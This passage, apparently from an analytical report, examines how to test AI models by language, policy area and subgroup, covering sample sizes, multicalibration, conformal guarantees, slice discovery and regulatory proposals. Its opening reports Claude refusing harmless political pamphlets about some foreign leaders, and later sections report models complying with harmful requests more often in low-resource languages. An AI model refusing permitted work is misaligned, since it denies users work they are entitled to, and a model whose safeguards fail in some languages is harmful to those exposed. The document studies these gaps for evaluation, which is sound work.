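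Over-refusal rates depend just as much on what the test contains. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, studied how AI systems respond to requests for political criticism. According to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The study came out before Fable 5.1, so it doesn't contradict that model's over-refusal rate of zero. But a set of harmless requests that mentioned only American and British politicians would not have revealed these refusals.

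None of Anthropic's seven languages is low-resource, so even a perfect score would leave Swahili, Yoruba and Javanese untested. Safety research also focuses mostly on English. Choi and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 300 publications on language model safety, which found that over 90% ignored other languages entirely. Many of the large multilingual benchmarks reuse the same few collections of English requests, so they can make the subject look better studied than it is.

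Publishing separate results for the seven languages would take Anthropic very little work, because it had to collect them to calculate the average. Adding Swahili or Yoruba would take more, because someone would have to translate or write the requests and speakers of the language would have to check the grades.

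## How much testing is needed and what can be guaranteed

Separate results for each group are only useful if each group has enough tests. Suppose a requirement allows a model to help with at most 1% of harmful requests in every language. A tester who sends ten harmful requests in Hindi and gets ten safe answers has learned little, because a model that helps with 10% of such requests would also give ten safe answers about a third of the time.

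### Testing a single stratum

If a model's failure rate in a stratum is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough tests that a model failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So the tester needs 299 tests without a failure. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of tests, which is about 60 for a limit of 5% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

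Many existing benchmarks are too small to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. *LSR* has 14 requests per language, so even a perfect result would only support a limit of 19%. A perfect result on Dahir's 100 Somali requests would support a limit of 3%. MultiJail's 315 requests are just enough to support a 1% limit in one language, but not separate 1% limits for theft, weapons and other kinds of harm in that language.

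The tests must also use different requests, drawn at random from those the requirement covers. Sending one request 300 times measures only how the model handles that request. The result doesn't apply to people trying to break the model, since they choose the wording most likely to work.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good models. A model that fails on only 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail a 299-request test about 26% of the time. Allowing a few failures fixes this but takes a longer test. A 773-request test that allows up to three failures still gives 95% confidence that a passing model's failure rate is below 1%, and the model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass 99% of the time.

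Grading errors matter more as the limit gets stricter. If a judge model wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model would fail the 299-request test 95% of the time. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, a failure rate of 2% would be measured as 1%. In the joint government test, the judge model disagreed with native speakers so often on Japanese answers that testing against a 1% limit in Japanese would require people to check every flagged answer and a large sample of the others.

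### Testing hundreds of strata

Combining Global-MMLU's 42 languages with Anthropic's 16 policy areas would make 672 strata. At 299 tests each, that is 200,928 tests.

With so many strata, some bad ones will pass by luck. If a model failed 1% of the time everywhere, about 34 of the 672 strata would still have no failures in 299 tests. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of error equally among the strata:

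0.99^n ≤ 0.05 / 672

n ≥ 945.8

Each stratum then needs 946 tests, for a total of about 636,000 across all strata, and the chance of wrongly passing even one stratum is at most 5%. The correction works even if results in different languages are related, as they will be when the requests are translations of each other. If all the results were independent, a more exact formula would save only two tests per stratum.

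A regulator needs the correction when approving strata one at a time, so that a company may offer a model in Hindi but not in Hausa, but not when approving the model only if every stratum passes. In the second case, a model that is bad in any one stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of approval.

Dialects and user groups multiply the total. The table assumes five dialects per language and four kinds of user, and allows no failures.

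| Strata | Number | Total at 299 tests each | Tests each, corrected | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 languages | 42 | 12,558 | 670 | 28,140 |
| × 16 policy areas | 672 | 200,928 | 946 | 635,712 |
| × 5 dialects | 3,360 | 1,004,640 | 1,106 | 3,716,160 |
| × 4 kinds of user | 13,440 | 4,018,560 | 1,244 | 16,719,360 |

The correction adds little as the number of strata grows. Going from 42 strata to 13,440 less than doubles the tests needed in each one. The total grows mainly because every stratum needs its own tests.

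Running 200,000 tests is feasible, since Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses for their study of refusals. But they used only 3,150 prompts, counting each translation as a separate prompt. The 672 strata would need 4,784 different requests in English and about 196,000 translations, and speakers of 41 languages would have to check the translations.

Loosening the limit for each stratum from 1% to 5% would greatly reduce the number of tests needed, to 59 per stratum and about 40,000 in total. A requirement could combine the looser limit with a much stricter one on the average, which the same 40,000 tests would measure precisely.

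### Borrowing strength from similar strata

Partial pooling reduces the number of tests by using results from similar strata. The estimate for each stratum is a compromise between its own results and the average of the others:

estimate = (x + m·p̄) / (n + m)

Here x is the number of failures in n tests of the stratum, p̄ is the average failure rate in similar strata, and m is the weight given to that average, measured in tests. m is large when the similar strata have nearly the same rates and small when their rates vary widely, in which case the estimate for each stratum depends mostly on its own tests.

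Suppose similar strata fail 0.5% of tests on average, and this average is given the same weight as 200 tests. A stratum with no failures in 100 tests then gets an estimated failure rate of 1/300, or 0.3%. In the usual Bayesian version of this calculation, those 100 clean tests give a 95% probability that the stratum's rate is below 1%. The 672 strata would need about 67,000 tests instead of 200,000.

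The saving depends on assuming that the strata are alike, meaning that nobody had a reason beforehand to expect this one to differ from the rest. If the stratum's failure rate is actually 2%, there is a 13% chance of seeing no failures in 100 tests, compared with a 0.2% chance in 299 tests. If five of 100 tests fail, pooling lowers the estimated failure rate from 5% to 2%.

Pooling is therefore least reliable for the unusual groups that a stratified requirement is meant to protect. An analyst with few Yoruba questions who pooled Claude Haiku 4.5's Yoruba results with those in the 13 other languages would have greatly overestimated the model's performance in Yoruba. Pooled models can also produce an estimate for a language that nobody has tested, but that estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the language resembles the tested ones.

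A more refined version estimates one effect for each language and one for each policy area, and adds them together. This requires estimating about 58 numbers instead of 672. It works if a language that is weak in one area is about equally weak in all of them, but it can't detect a problem that occurs only in one combination of language and policy area.

### Fair on each trait, unfair on the combination

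*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical example to show how much results for separate traits can differ from results for combinations of them. In a population split evenly by race and gender, a program approves only Black men and white women. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white ones, so it looks fair on either trait alone. But it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

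The same can happen with a language model. In this invented example, the four combinations are equally common and the figures are failure rates.

| | Medical questions | Legal questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Hindi | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The model would meet a 5% failure limit for each language and each subject, even though it fails on 10% of medical questions in Hindi. Adding a language effect to a subject effect would give an estimated failure rate of 5% for all four combinations of language and subject.

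Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common methods for making programs fairer often equalised results for single traits but left large gaps for combinations of traits.

Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness for every group in a large family 𝒢, such as all combinations of a set of traits. A program satisfies their requirement if, for every group g in the family,

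(share of people in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. Multiplying by the group's share means that small groups get little protection. At γ = 0.01, the approval rate can differ from the overall rate by 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of people, and by any amount for a group of 1%. If we apply the formula to error rates in *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's result for darker-skinned women is 0.21 × (0.208 − 0.063), or 0.03. A tolerance of 0.05 would have allowed it.

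Checking a large family of groups takes less data than the table of strata suggests. Twenty yes-or-no traits define about a million groups, each made up of the people who have every trait in some subset. Each person belongs to many of these groups, so one test counts towards all of them. With the Bonferroni correction, each group needs 1,678 clean tests. If every group makes up at least 1% of the tests, about 168,000 tests are enough, which is fewer than 672 separate strata need without any correction. The number of tests needed depends much more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups.

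Counting groups doesn't work for infinite families, such as all age ranges, so Kearns and colleagues use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family can divide in every possible way. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2 because a range can include both, either one, or neither of two people of different ages, but no range can include a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old while leaving out a 30-year-old. The data needed to check a fixed program grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the square of the allowed error.

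Searching for failing groups can be harder than getting enough data to test them. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as finding the best simple rule for predicting an outcome when no rule predicts it perfectly. No known method solves this quickly in every case, even when the groups are simple combinations of traits, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. A tester can train a simple program to predict which questions a model will get wrong from their language, dialect and subject. If the program predicts better than a constant guess, its rule points to a failing group, but such a group may exist even if the program does no better.

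### Multicalibration

Another way to protect overlapping groups is to warn users accurately when an answer may be wrong. A program that attaches a probability to each answer is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right should be right. Language models are often calibrated in one language but not in others. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, and that Aya models were overconfident in every language.

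Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extended the standard to many groups at once. Let x_i be the prediction for case i and p_i the true probability. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, for every value v that it predicts,

|v − average of p_i over the cases in S with x_i = v| ≤ α

except on at most a share α of the group. It is multicalibrated on a family 𝒞 if it is α-calibrated on every group in 𝒞. The groups can overlap.

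They also gave a simple procedure for a weaker goal, which is to get the average prediction right in every group:

1. Start with the same prediction for every case.
2. For each group in the family, compare the average prediction with the average outcome in the data.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in the group by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a shift.

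The procedure eventually stops because each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall. If every group contains at least a share γ of the cases and the measurements are exact, a tolerance of α requires at most about 1/(4α²γ) shifts. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points and groups of at least 1% of the cases, the limit is about 10,000 shifts.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, except on medical questions in Hindi, where it is right 50% of the time. English and Hindi are equally common, and so are medical and other questions. The predictor starts at 80% for everything, and the family has two groups, Hindi questions and medical questions. The model's true average accuracy in each group is 65%. The first shift lowers all Hindi predictions by 15 points. Medical predictions then average 72.5%, so the second shift lowers them by 7.5 points. After more shifts,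 the predictions approach 60% for medical questions in Hindi, and 70% for other Hindi questions and for medical questions in English.

Both group averages are now right, but all three of these predictions are wrong by 10 points. The full multicalibration procedure then checks each prediction value separately within each group. Among Hindi questions with a prediction of 60%, only 50% of answers are right, so the procedure lowers that prediction to 50%. It corrects the other predictions in the same way and ends with the true values.

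The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 672 groups to a million only about doubles it. Reducing the error takes much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples for an error of ε when the number of groups may grow as the error shrinks, while ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. This result weights each group's error by the group's size, so its guarantee is weak for very small groups.

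Researchers have begun to apply this to language models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts scores that predict whether an answer is reliable, so that they are accurate on average for each of several overlapping kinds of prompt and response, such as medical questions. A company could use such scores to send doubtful answers to a person.

Multicalibration doesn't make the answers any better, though. In the example, the corrected predictor accurately estimates that the model is right half the time on medical questions in Hindi. Hindi speakers get a warning but still get worse answers. A regulator would need to add a limit on failures.

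### Why no test covers every possible group

Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect program can get good results for every group, whether or not anyone has named it, because the cases it got wrong are themselves a group, with a failure rate of 100%. Ignoring very small groups doesn't help much.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies what can be guaranteed for programs that predict a range instead of a single number, such as that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. A standard method called split conformal prediction guarantees that such ranges contain the true value 95% of the time, whatever the data look like. It measures the program's errors on cases the program didn't learn from, then makes the range wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors.

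That guarantee is an average over all patients. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older ones. The stronger guarantee would be 95% for each individual input x:

P(true value is in the range | input = x) ≥ 95% for almost every x

Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data. When inputs never repeat, the data contain no other case like x, so the outcome at x could be anything. To keep the promise without assumptions, a method must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

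Barber and colleagues required 95% coverage only in groups that make up at least a share δ of the population, such as 10%. This weaker requirement still applies to every such group, however strangely defined, and they proved that it is almost as hard to meet as the stronger one.

To see why, suppose we draw a billion cases from the real world and create a second world in which only those cases occur. A researcher who samples a thousand cases from either world will almost certainly never see the same one twice, so she can't tell the two worlds apart. But in the second world each input has only one outcome, so the inputs with unusual outcomes form a group that can be defined by the inputs alone. If that group is large enough, the guarantee has to hold for it. Because the samples look the same in both worlds, the method must also cover the unusual outcomes in the real one, which requires very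 wide ranges.

The best available method is therefore not much better than the crude one of making the average so good that no large group can be bad. If the overall failure rate is at most αδ, no group that makes up at least δ of the data can have a failure rate above α. To guarantee 95% coverage this way in every group that makes up at least 10% of the data, the average coverage has to be 99.5%.

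The same reasoning applies to a limit on a language model's failures. Suppose the limit is 1% in every group that makes up at least 1/672 of requests. The overall failure rate would have to be below 0.0015%, and showing this would take about 201,000 random tests without a single failure. Testing 672 equal strata separately, also with no failures, would take almost exactly the same number. So a model that passed all 201,000 random tests would meet the limit in every group of that size, including groups nobody had thought of. No current model is close to a failure rate this low. Claude Fable 5.1's unsafe-response rate in Anthropic's chat product was 0.47%, more than 300 times the required rate.

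Unlike the inputs in the theorem, some prompts are sent more than once, but most long prompts are practically unique, so this exception doesn't help much. Asking for an estimate of the failure rate instead of a range doesn't help either. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar limits for estimating the average outcome at a given input, and a failure rate is such an average.

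### Guarantees for a chosen family of groups

The impossibility result no longer applies when the family of groups is simple enough. Barber and colleagues proved that a version of split conformal prediction can cover every sufficiently large group in a family if the family's VC dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)², where n is the number of examples used to set the ranges. Under suitable assumptions, the ranges are nearly as narrow as possible.

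Some natural families are not simple enough. A tester might want a guarantee for every set of similar requests, meaning requests whose internal vectors in the model are close together. If those vectors have 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a small language model, this family has a VC dimension of 4,097. By Barber and colleagues' result, about 2,000 examples would then give a guarantee no better than the crude method's, and a useful guarantee could take many millions.

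Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to choose anything between the average and the individual guarantee. They start from the fact that exact 95% coverage for every individual input is the same as

E[f(X) · (C − 0.95)] = 0 for every function f

where X is the input, C is 1 if the range contains the true value and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all cases. The function f gives a weight to each input. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation says only that average coverage is 95%. If f is 1 for Hindi requests and 0 for others, it says that coverage is 95% in Hindi.

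Instead of every function, Gibbs and colleagues require the equation only for a chosen class. If the class consists of weighted sums of group indicators, their method guarantees exact coverage in every listed group, even when the groups overlap. Exact coverage requires some randomness in the ranges. Without it, coverage in a group is at least 95% and at most

95% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of the group)

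If 100,000 examples were split equally among 42 languages, and the languages and 16 policy areas were treated as 58 overlapping groups, coverage in each language would lie between 95% and 97.4%. This guarantee doesn't apply to combinations of a language and a policy area unless they are also included as groups. It is also an average over the sets of examples one might have collected, so coverage can fall below 95% with an unlucky set.

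The same method's guarantee also holds under some changes in who uses a model. If Hindi requests became three times as common, coverage would still be 95%, because the change affects only the weights of groups on the list. For very flexible classes of functions, exact coverage is impossible, but Gibbs and colleagues can estimate how far coverage will fall short for a given change.

This protection has drawbacks. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method produced much larger prediction sets than necessary and took more computing for each new case. On a multiple-choice exam, a larger set might mean an answer of "B, C or D", which is more likely to include the right option but less useful.

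### Groups that nobody has listed

None of these guarantees ensures that the list contains the groups that matter, and medical researchers learned early that a list can easily miss them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall score, the chance that it rates a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without, was 0.87.

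A radiologist reviewing the missed cases noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lung cases already had a drain. The program scored 0.94 on these cases and 0.77 on the rest. It had partly learned to recognise the treatment instead of the disease, and it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, because the data contained an important group that nobody had labelled.

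They compared three ways of finding such groups. In one, experts list and label subgroups in advance. This method showed that a very accurate program for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. It covers only the subgroups the experts think of, and new treatments can make the list outdated. In another, experts read through a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may miss rare patterns.

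The third way is automatic slice discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped X-rays by how similar they looked to the program and compared error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, since drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster. It mostly failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where the high-error and low-error clusters had similar shares of a subgroup with much worse results.

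One reason for such failures is that a model may not represent the difference that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training teaches networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task, so a search through their internal vectors can miss failures that this variation causes. If a language model represented Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic almost identically, the two might not form separate clusters even if the model failed more often in one of them. Using labels instead of vectors doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter in medicine don't always match the information developers record about their images.

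Researchers have extended slice discovery to language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, while Bohacek and colleagues search for concepts that a model handles poorly. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the human work by having a program choose which errors an annotator checks. In a test on toxic comments, this method sorted the errors competitively for several groups with only 2–10% of the labels. But people had already defined those groups, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method finds groups nobody has thought of.

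### Why finding nothing proves little

A search over many groups will usually find some that look bad by chance. If a tester checks 41 properties that have nothing to do with a model's errors, about two will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Stricter rules avoid these false alarms but also miss real problems.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured both effects with an auditing procedure called JANUS. For each property of a question, such as its length, JANUS compares the model's error rate on questions with and without the property. It then shuffles the labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce. A property that passes this step must also have an error difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on a separate set of questions.

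One study used JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first test, designed for the study, the model had to find a code by looking things up in linked tables. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and several related ones. The study then used samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. An existing search tool, SliceLine, found groups of questions with high error rates in both, but JANUS confirmed nothing in either.

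Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes, with one real difference built in, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Audit | Questions | Properties | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

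JANUS would have missed a real 15-point difference more than 90% of the time. A difference had to reach about 36 points in the first two and 46 in the third to be confirmed in 80% of audits. The model could therefore have serious weaknesses on either public benchmark that the audit was very unlikely to find.

Standard statistical tests also confirmed nothing on the two benchmarks, so JANUS isn't unusually weak in this respect. The main problem was that there were too few questions. By a rough calculation, checking 41 properties with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 1,600 questions if each property applied to half of them. A property that applied to only 5% of questions would require nearly 9,000.

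Even a very large search can't find a failing group that is missing from the data. If a test set has no Hausa, searching it won't reveal that the model fails in Hausa. So slice discovery can add groups to a list but can't show that the list is complete. A suspicious group's problem will also probably look worse than it is on the questions that revealed it, which is another reason to test the group with new questions before adding it to the list.

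A regulator can therefore get a guarantee for a family of groups fixed in advance, if the family is simple enough and each group is large enough to test. No amount of testing can give the same guarantee for every possible group unless the model almost never fails.

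## Ways to choose the groups a requirement must cover

Testing can give a guarantee only for groups chosen in advance. Engineers who build vehicle safety systems also have to choose what to cover, and their method is the obvious one to copy. They first define an operating domain, which describes the roads, weather, speeds and people the system must handle. They then set a maximum failure rate for that domain and check results separately for conditions such as distance, light or type of pedestrian.

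Several standards guide this work. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the job. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also cites PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, which cover how to describe the operating domain.

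### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for cars. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a trained program uses a camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not, and the car brakes if it is one. The researchers built and tested SMIRK in a simulator and warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

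SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately very small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Within that domain, SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians closer than 50 metres. It missed 3.2% in the final test.

The researchers also counted results separately for near, far, running, walking and partly visible pedestrians, and for men, women and children. They required SMIRK to recognise people whatever their pose, size or appearance, but did not set a separate failure rate for each group. SMIRK missed 226 of 1,031 partly visible pedestrians, or 22%, which is three times the limit for nearby pedestrians as a whole. These images are so rare that SMIRK could have missed all of them and still met the limit.

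This failure may not matter much on the road. The people involved were at the edge of the camera image, so they would usually be easier to detect a moment earlier or later. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. The drives were needed to show this because the average would have been much the same if the failure had been dangerous.

SMIRK has a filter that rejects images unlike its training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Adding the filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed a man from 54 to 2,600 out of about 67,600, but raised the number for women only from 74 to 87. The only man in this test set was a construction worker, and the training set had no construction workers, so the filter probably rejected images of him because of his clothes. The group to add would then be people in work clothes,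 a group that a breakdown by sex doesn't identify.

A single limit can also be too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise driving models can tolerate and found that one overall limit was needlessly cautious in four of six scenarios. A separate limit for each scenario would let engineers use the system in more conditions, so stratified requirements can benefit developers too.

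### Why a road is easier to list than a conversation

SMIRK's designers could list nearly all the groups to cover because they could exclude some conditions, as a car maker does by switching a feature off in snow or above a certain speed. The remaining situations vary in a few physical properties, each with a limited range. Pedestrians' running speed, for example, stays below 60 km/h. The designers divided six such properties into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations.

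Even this small list is hard to cover. The researchers describe their 25 chosen drives as covering every pair of values, such as a child with each walking direction. But six pedestrian types and five directions make 30 pairs, and each drive can cover only one of those pairs. None of the 25 has a child moving straight towards the car. For full self-driving, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines driving conditions with 21 behaviours to generate test scenarios, and proposes searching the logs of cars in use for gaps in coverage.

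A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. Its developer can publish a list of supported languages, but users can still type in any other language, mix two in one sentence or write one in another's alphabet. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) points out that 7,000 languages could be blended into millions of hybrids, too many to cover with tests that only send prompts and read answers. Limiting a requirement to one deployment would restore something like an operating domain. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service for reproductive health information in Tagalog. However, the general model would then have no requirement of its own.

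### An invented model

Suppose a developer has tested a model in 42 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. The unsafe-response rate is 1% in 40 of them, including English, and 20% in the other two, Maltese and Igbo. Maltese has about half a million speakers and Igbo about 31 million. The developer tested Arabic only in its standard written form. The true rate in Moroccan Arabic, which nobody has tested, is 15%.

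The average over the 42 languages is 1.9%, so the model would meet a 2% limit on the average. Any proposal below that needs a limit for each group uses an assumed limit of 5%.

### Lists written into law

Listing the groups in law gives every developer the same test. Developers know in advance which groups count and can't leave out the ones their models serve badly. Legislators answer to voters for the choice of groups.

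The EU's AI Act only partly specifies which groups a requirement must cover. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state, when appropriate, how well it performs for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used, and the technical documentation must also give its accuracy for them. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants or score people's credit, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2026 for systems such as the screening and credit programs, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider has to check which dates are in force.

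Under these provisions, the groups depend on the product's intended use, much as they do for a pedestrian detector. The provisions don't name the groups or set a maximum failure rate. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models don't require results by group, so the invented model could go on sale as it is. If a company used it to build a hiring tool for Malta, the company might have to report how well the tool works for Maltese speakers.

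Kanepajs and colleagues want the EU to go further, starting with the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers would report what a model can do in each of the 24 official EU languages. They would also report how easily people can get around its safety training in every language, official or not. The safety reporting would cover more languages because an attacker can use any of them, while a model's useful abilities matter most in the languages people will use it in.

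Their legal argument rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. They argue that a model that met basic safety standards only in some languages could lead to violations. Their argument is weaker for private companies, because the duty of linguistic inclusion they describe falls on public institutions.

They also showed that a first test is cheap. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the 24 languages to five leading models of 2024, for a total of $134.54. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied with harmful requests significantly more often in languages with less text, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B did not. Machine translation and automatic grading kept the cost low, but in Latvian, 2 of the 19 harmful requests that models accepted had become harmless in translation.

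But official status is a poor guide to who needs protection. Kanepajs and colleagues count only 2.2 million people in the EU whose mother tongue is one of its low-resource official languages. Many more residents speak Arabic or Turkish, neither of which is official, and the EU has over 60 national and regional languages. Kanepajs and colleagues respond that the 24 official languages are a starting point and that the list can grow as tests improve. A 5% limit in each official language would block the invented model because of Maltese. Once the developer had fixed Maltese, the model would pass even with Igbo still at 20%.

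Their second list covers all languages, but nobody can test 7,000 of them, so someone still has to choose a sample.

### Tiers of languages

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, proposed a way to choose languages when testing whether AI models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers would run a full set of tests on a first tier of languages, selected by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. They would run basic tests on a second tier. Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety standard and targeted research.

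This is the most practical of the proposals because it does not depend on thorough tests in every language, which are impossible. A test of weapons knowledge in Hausa needs someone who knows both the weapons and Hausa. Export-control laws may also restrict who can see the questions.

But the tiers could preserve the gaps they are meant to close. If having more resources available helps a language qualify for the first tier, languages with few tests today will keep getting few. The brief also gives no numbers, so a developer could call almost any plan tiered. The best answer to the first concern is the brief's own point that attackers can use any language, so tests of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify.

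The result for the invented model depends on how the developer fills in the details. Igbo would probably reach the second tier because it has 31 million speakers, and Maltese might fall into the third. The model would fail in both languages if the minimum standard were 5%. The brief calls for developers to take dialects into account, so a careful developer would have tested Moroccan Arabic, but the tiers themselves don't require it.

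The Frontier Model Forum adds that tests of dangerous knowledge should measure how much a model helps beyond what the user could find elsewhere, not just whether it breaks a rule. If most of the unsafe answers in Igbo were too garbled to use, the 20% figure would overstate the danger.

### A floor for the worst group

Another rule holds every tested language to the same standard, so that good results in English can't make up for bad ones in Igbo. Nobody has to judge which languages matter more. The rule is also easy to explain to the people it protects: nobody gets a model that fails on more than 5% of harmful requests in their language.

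The drawback is that poor results in one language can keep the model from everyone. A useful medical assistant could be withheld from hundreds of millions of people because of one language with half a million speakers. A model can also miss the requirement by chance. If its true failure rate were 3% in all 42 languages, running 100 tests in each would show a rate above 5% in at least one language 97% of the time. With 1,000 tests in each, this would almost never happen.

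Adding a language can make the rule harder to meet but never easier. A developer who tests 42 languages is more likely to fail than one who tests ten, so developers shouldn't choose the list themselves. A regulator could reduce delays by approving a model one language at a time. That would work for a customer-service assistant, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using a language the regulator hadn't approved.

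The invented model fails in Maltese and Igbo, but the rule does nothing about Moroccan Arabic, because no result exists for it.

### A maximum gap from English

A regulator may not know what failure rate is acceptable, particularly for a new kind of task. It can instead limit the difference in failure rate between each language and English. This standard also rises as performance in English improves, so speakers of other languages benefit too. A limit of five percentage points would catch both of the invented model's weak languages, where the gap is 19 points.

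Under the rule, a developer could close the gap by making English worse instead of improving Maltese. If the invented model's rate in English rose from 1% to 15%, its gap with Maltese would fall to five points, but the model would be no safer for Maltese speakers. Few developers would do this on purpose, since English speakers are among their most valuable customers.

More realistically, the rule could block an improvement. Suppose an old version failed on 6% of requests in English and 10% in Maltese, and a new one fails on 1% and 8%. The new version is safer in both languages, but the rule would keep people on the old one because the gap has grown from four points to seven.

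A limit on the gap would also pass a model that is equally bad in every language, and a limit that checks only for languages worse than English would have passed the Grok models that were least safe in English. Adding a fixed limit that applies to English too can address most of these problems. The fixed limit would then decide most cases, and the gap would be more useful as a warning sign that developers must explain than as a reason to block a release.

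### Strata chosen by users

The people who rely on a model often know better than a regulator which groups matter. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users select and weight the kinds of prompts in the LMArena data and see how the model rankings change. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for this work would have overlooked them.

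Ten people with experience in building or testing AI tried the tool and mostly used it sensibly. One ignored a model's perfect record in a category of mathematics teaching because it was based on too few votes. Another, who was choosing a model for mathematics education, left out topics beyond the early undergraduate level. But ten experts are a poor guide to how a busy purchasing department would behave. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose groups that reflect narrow aims, an incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases.

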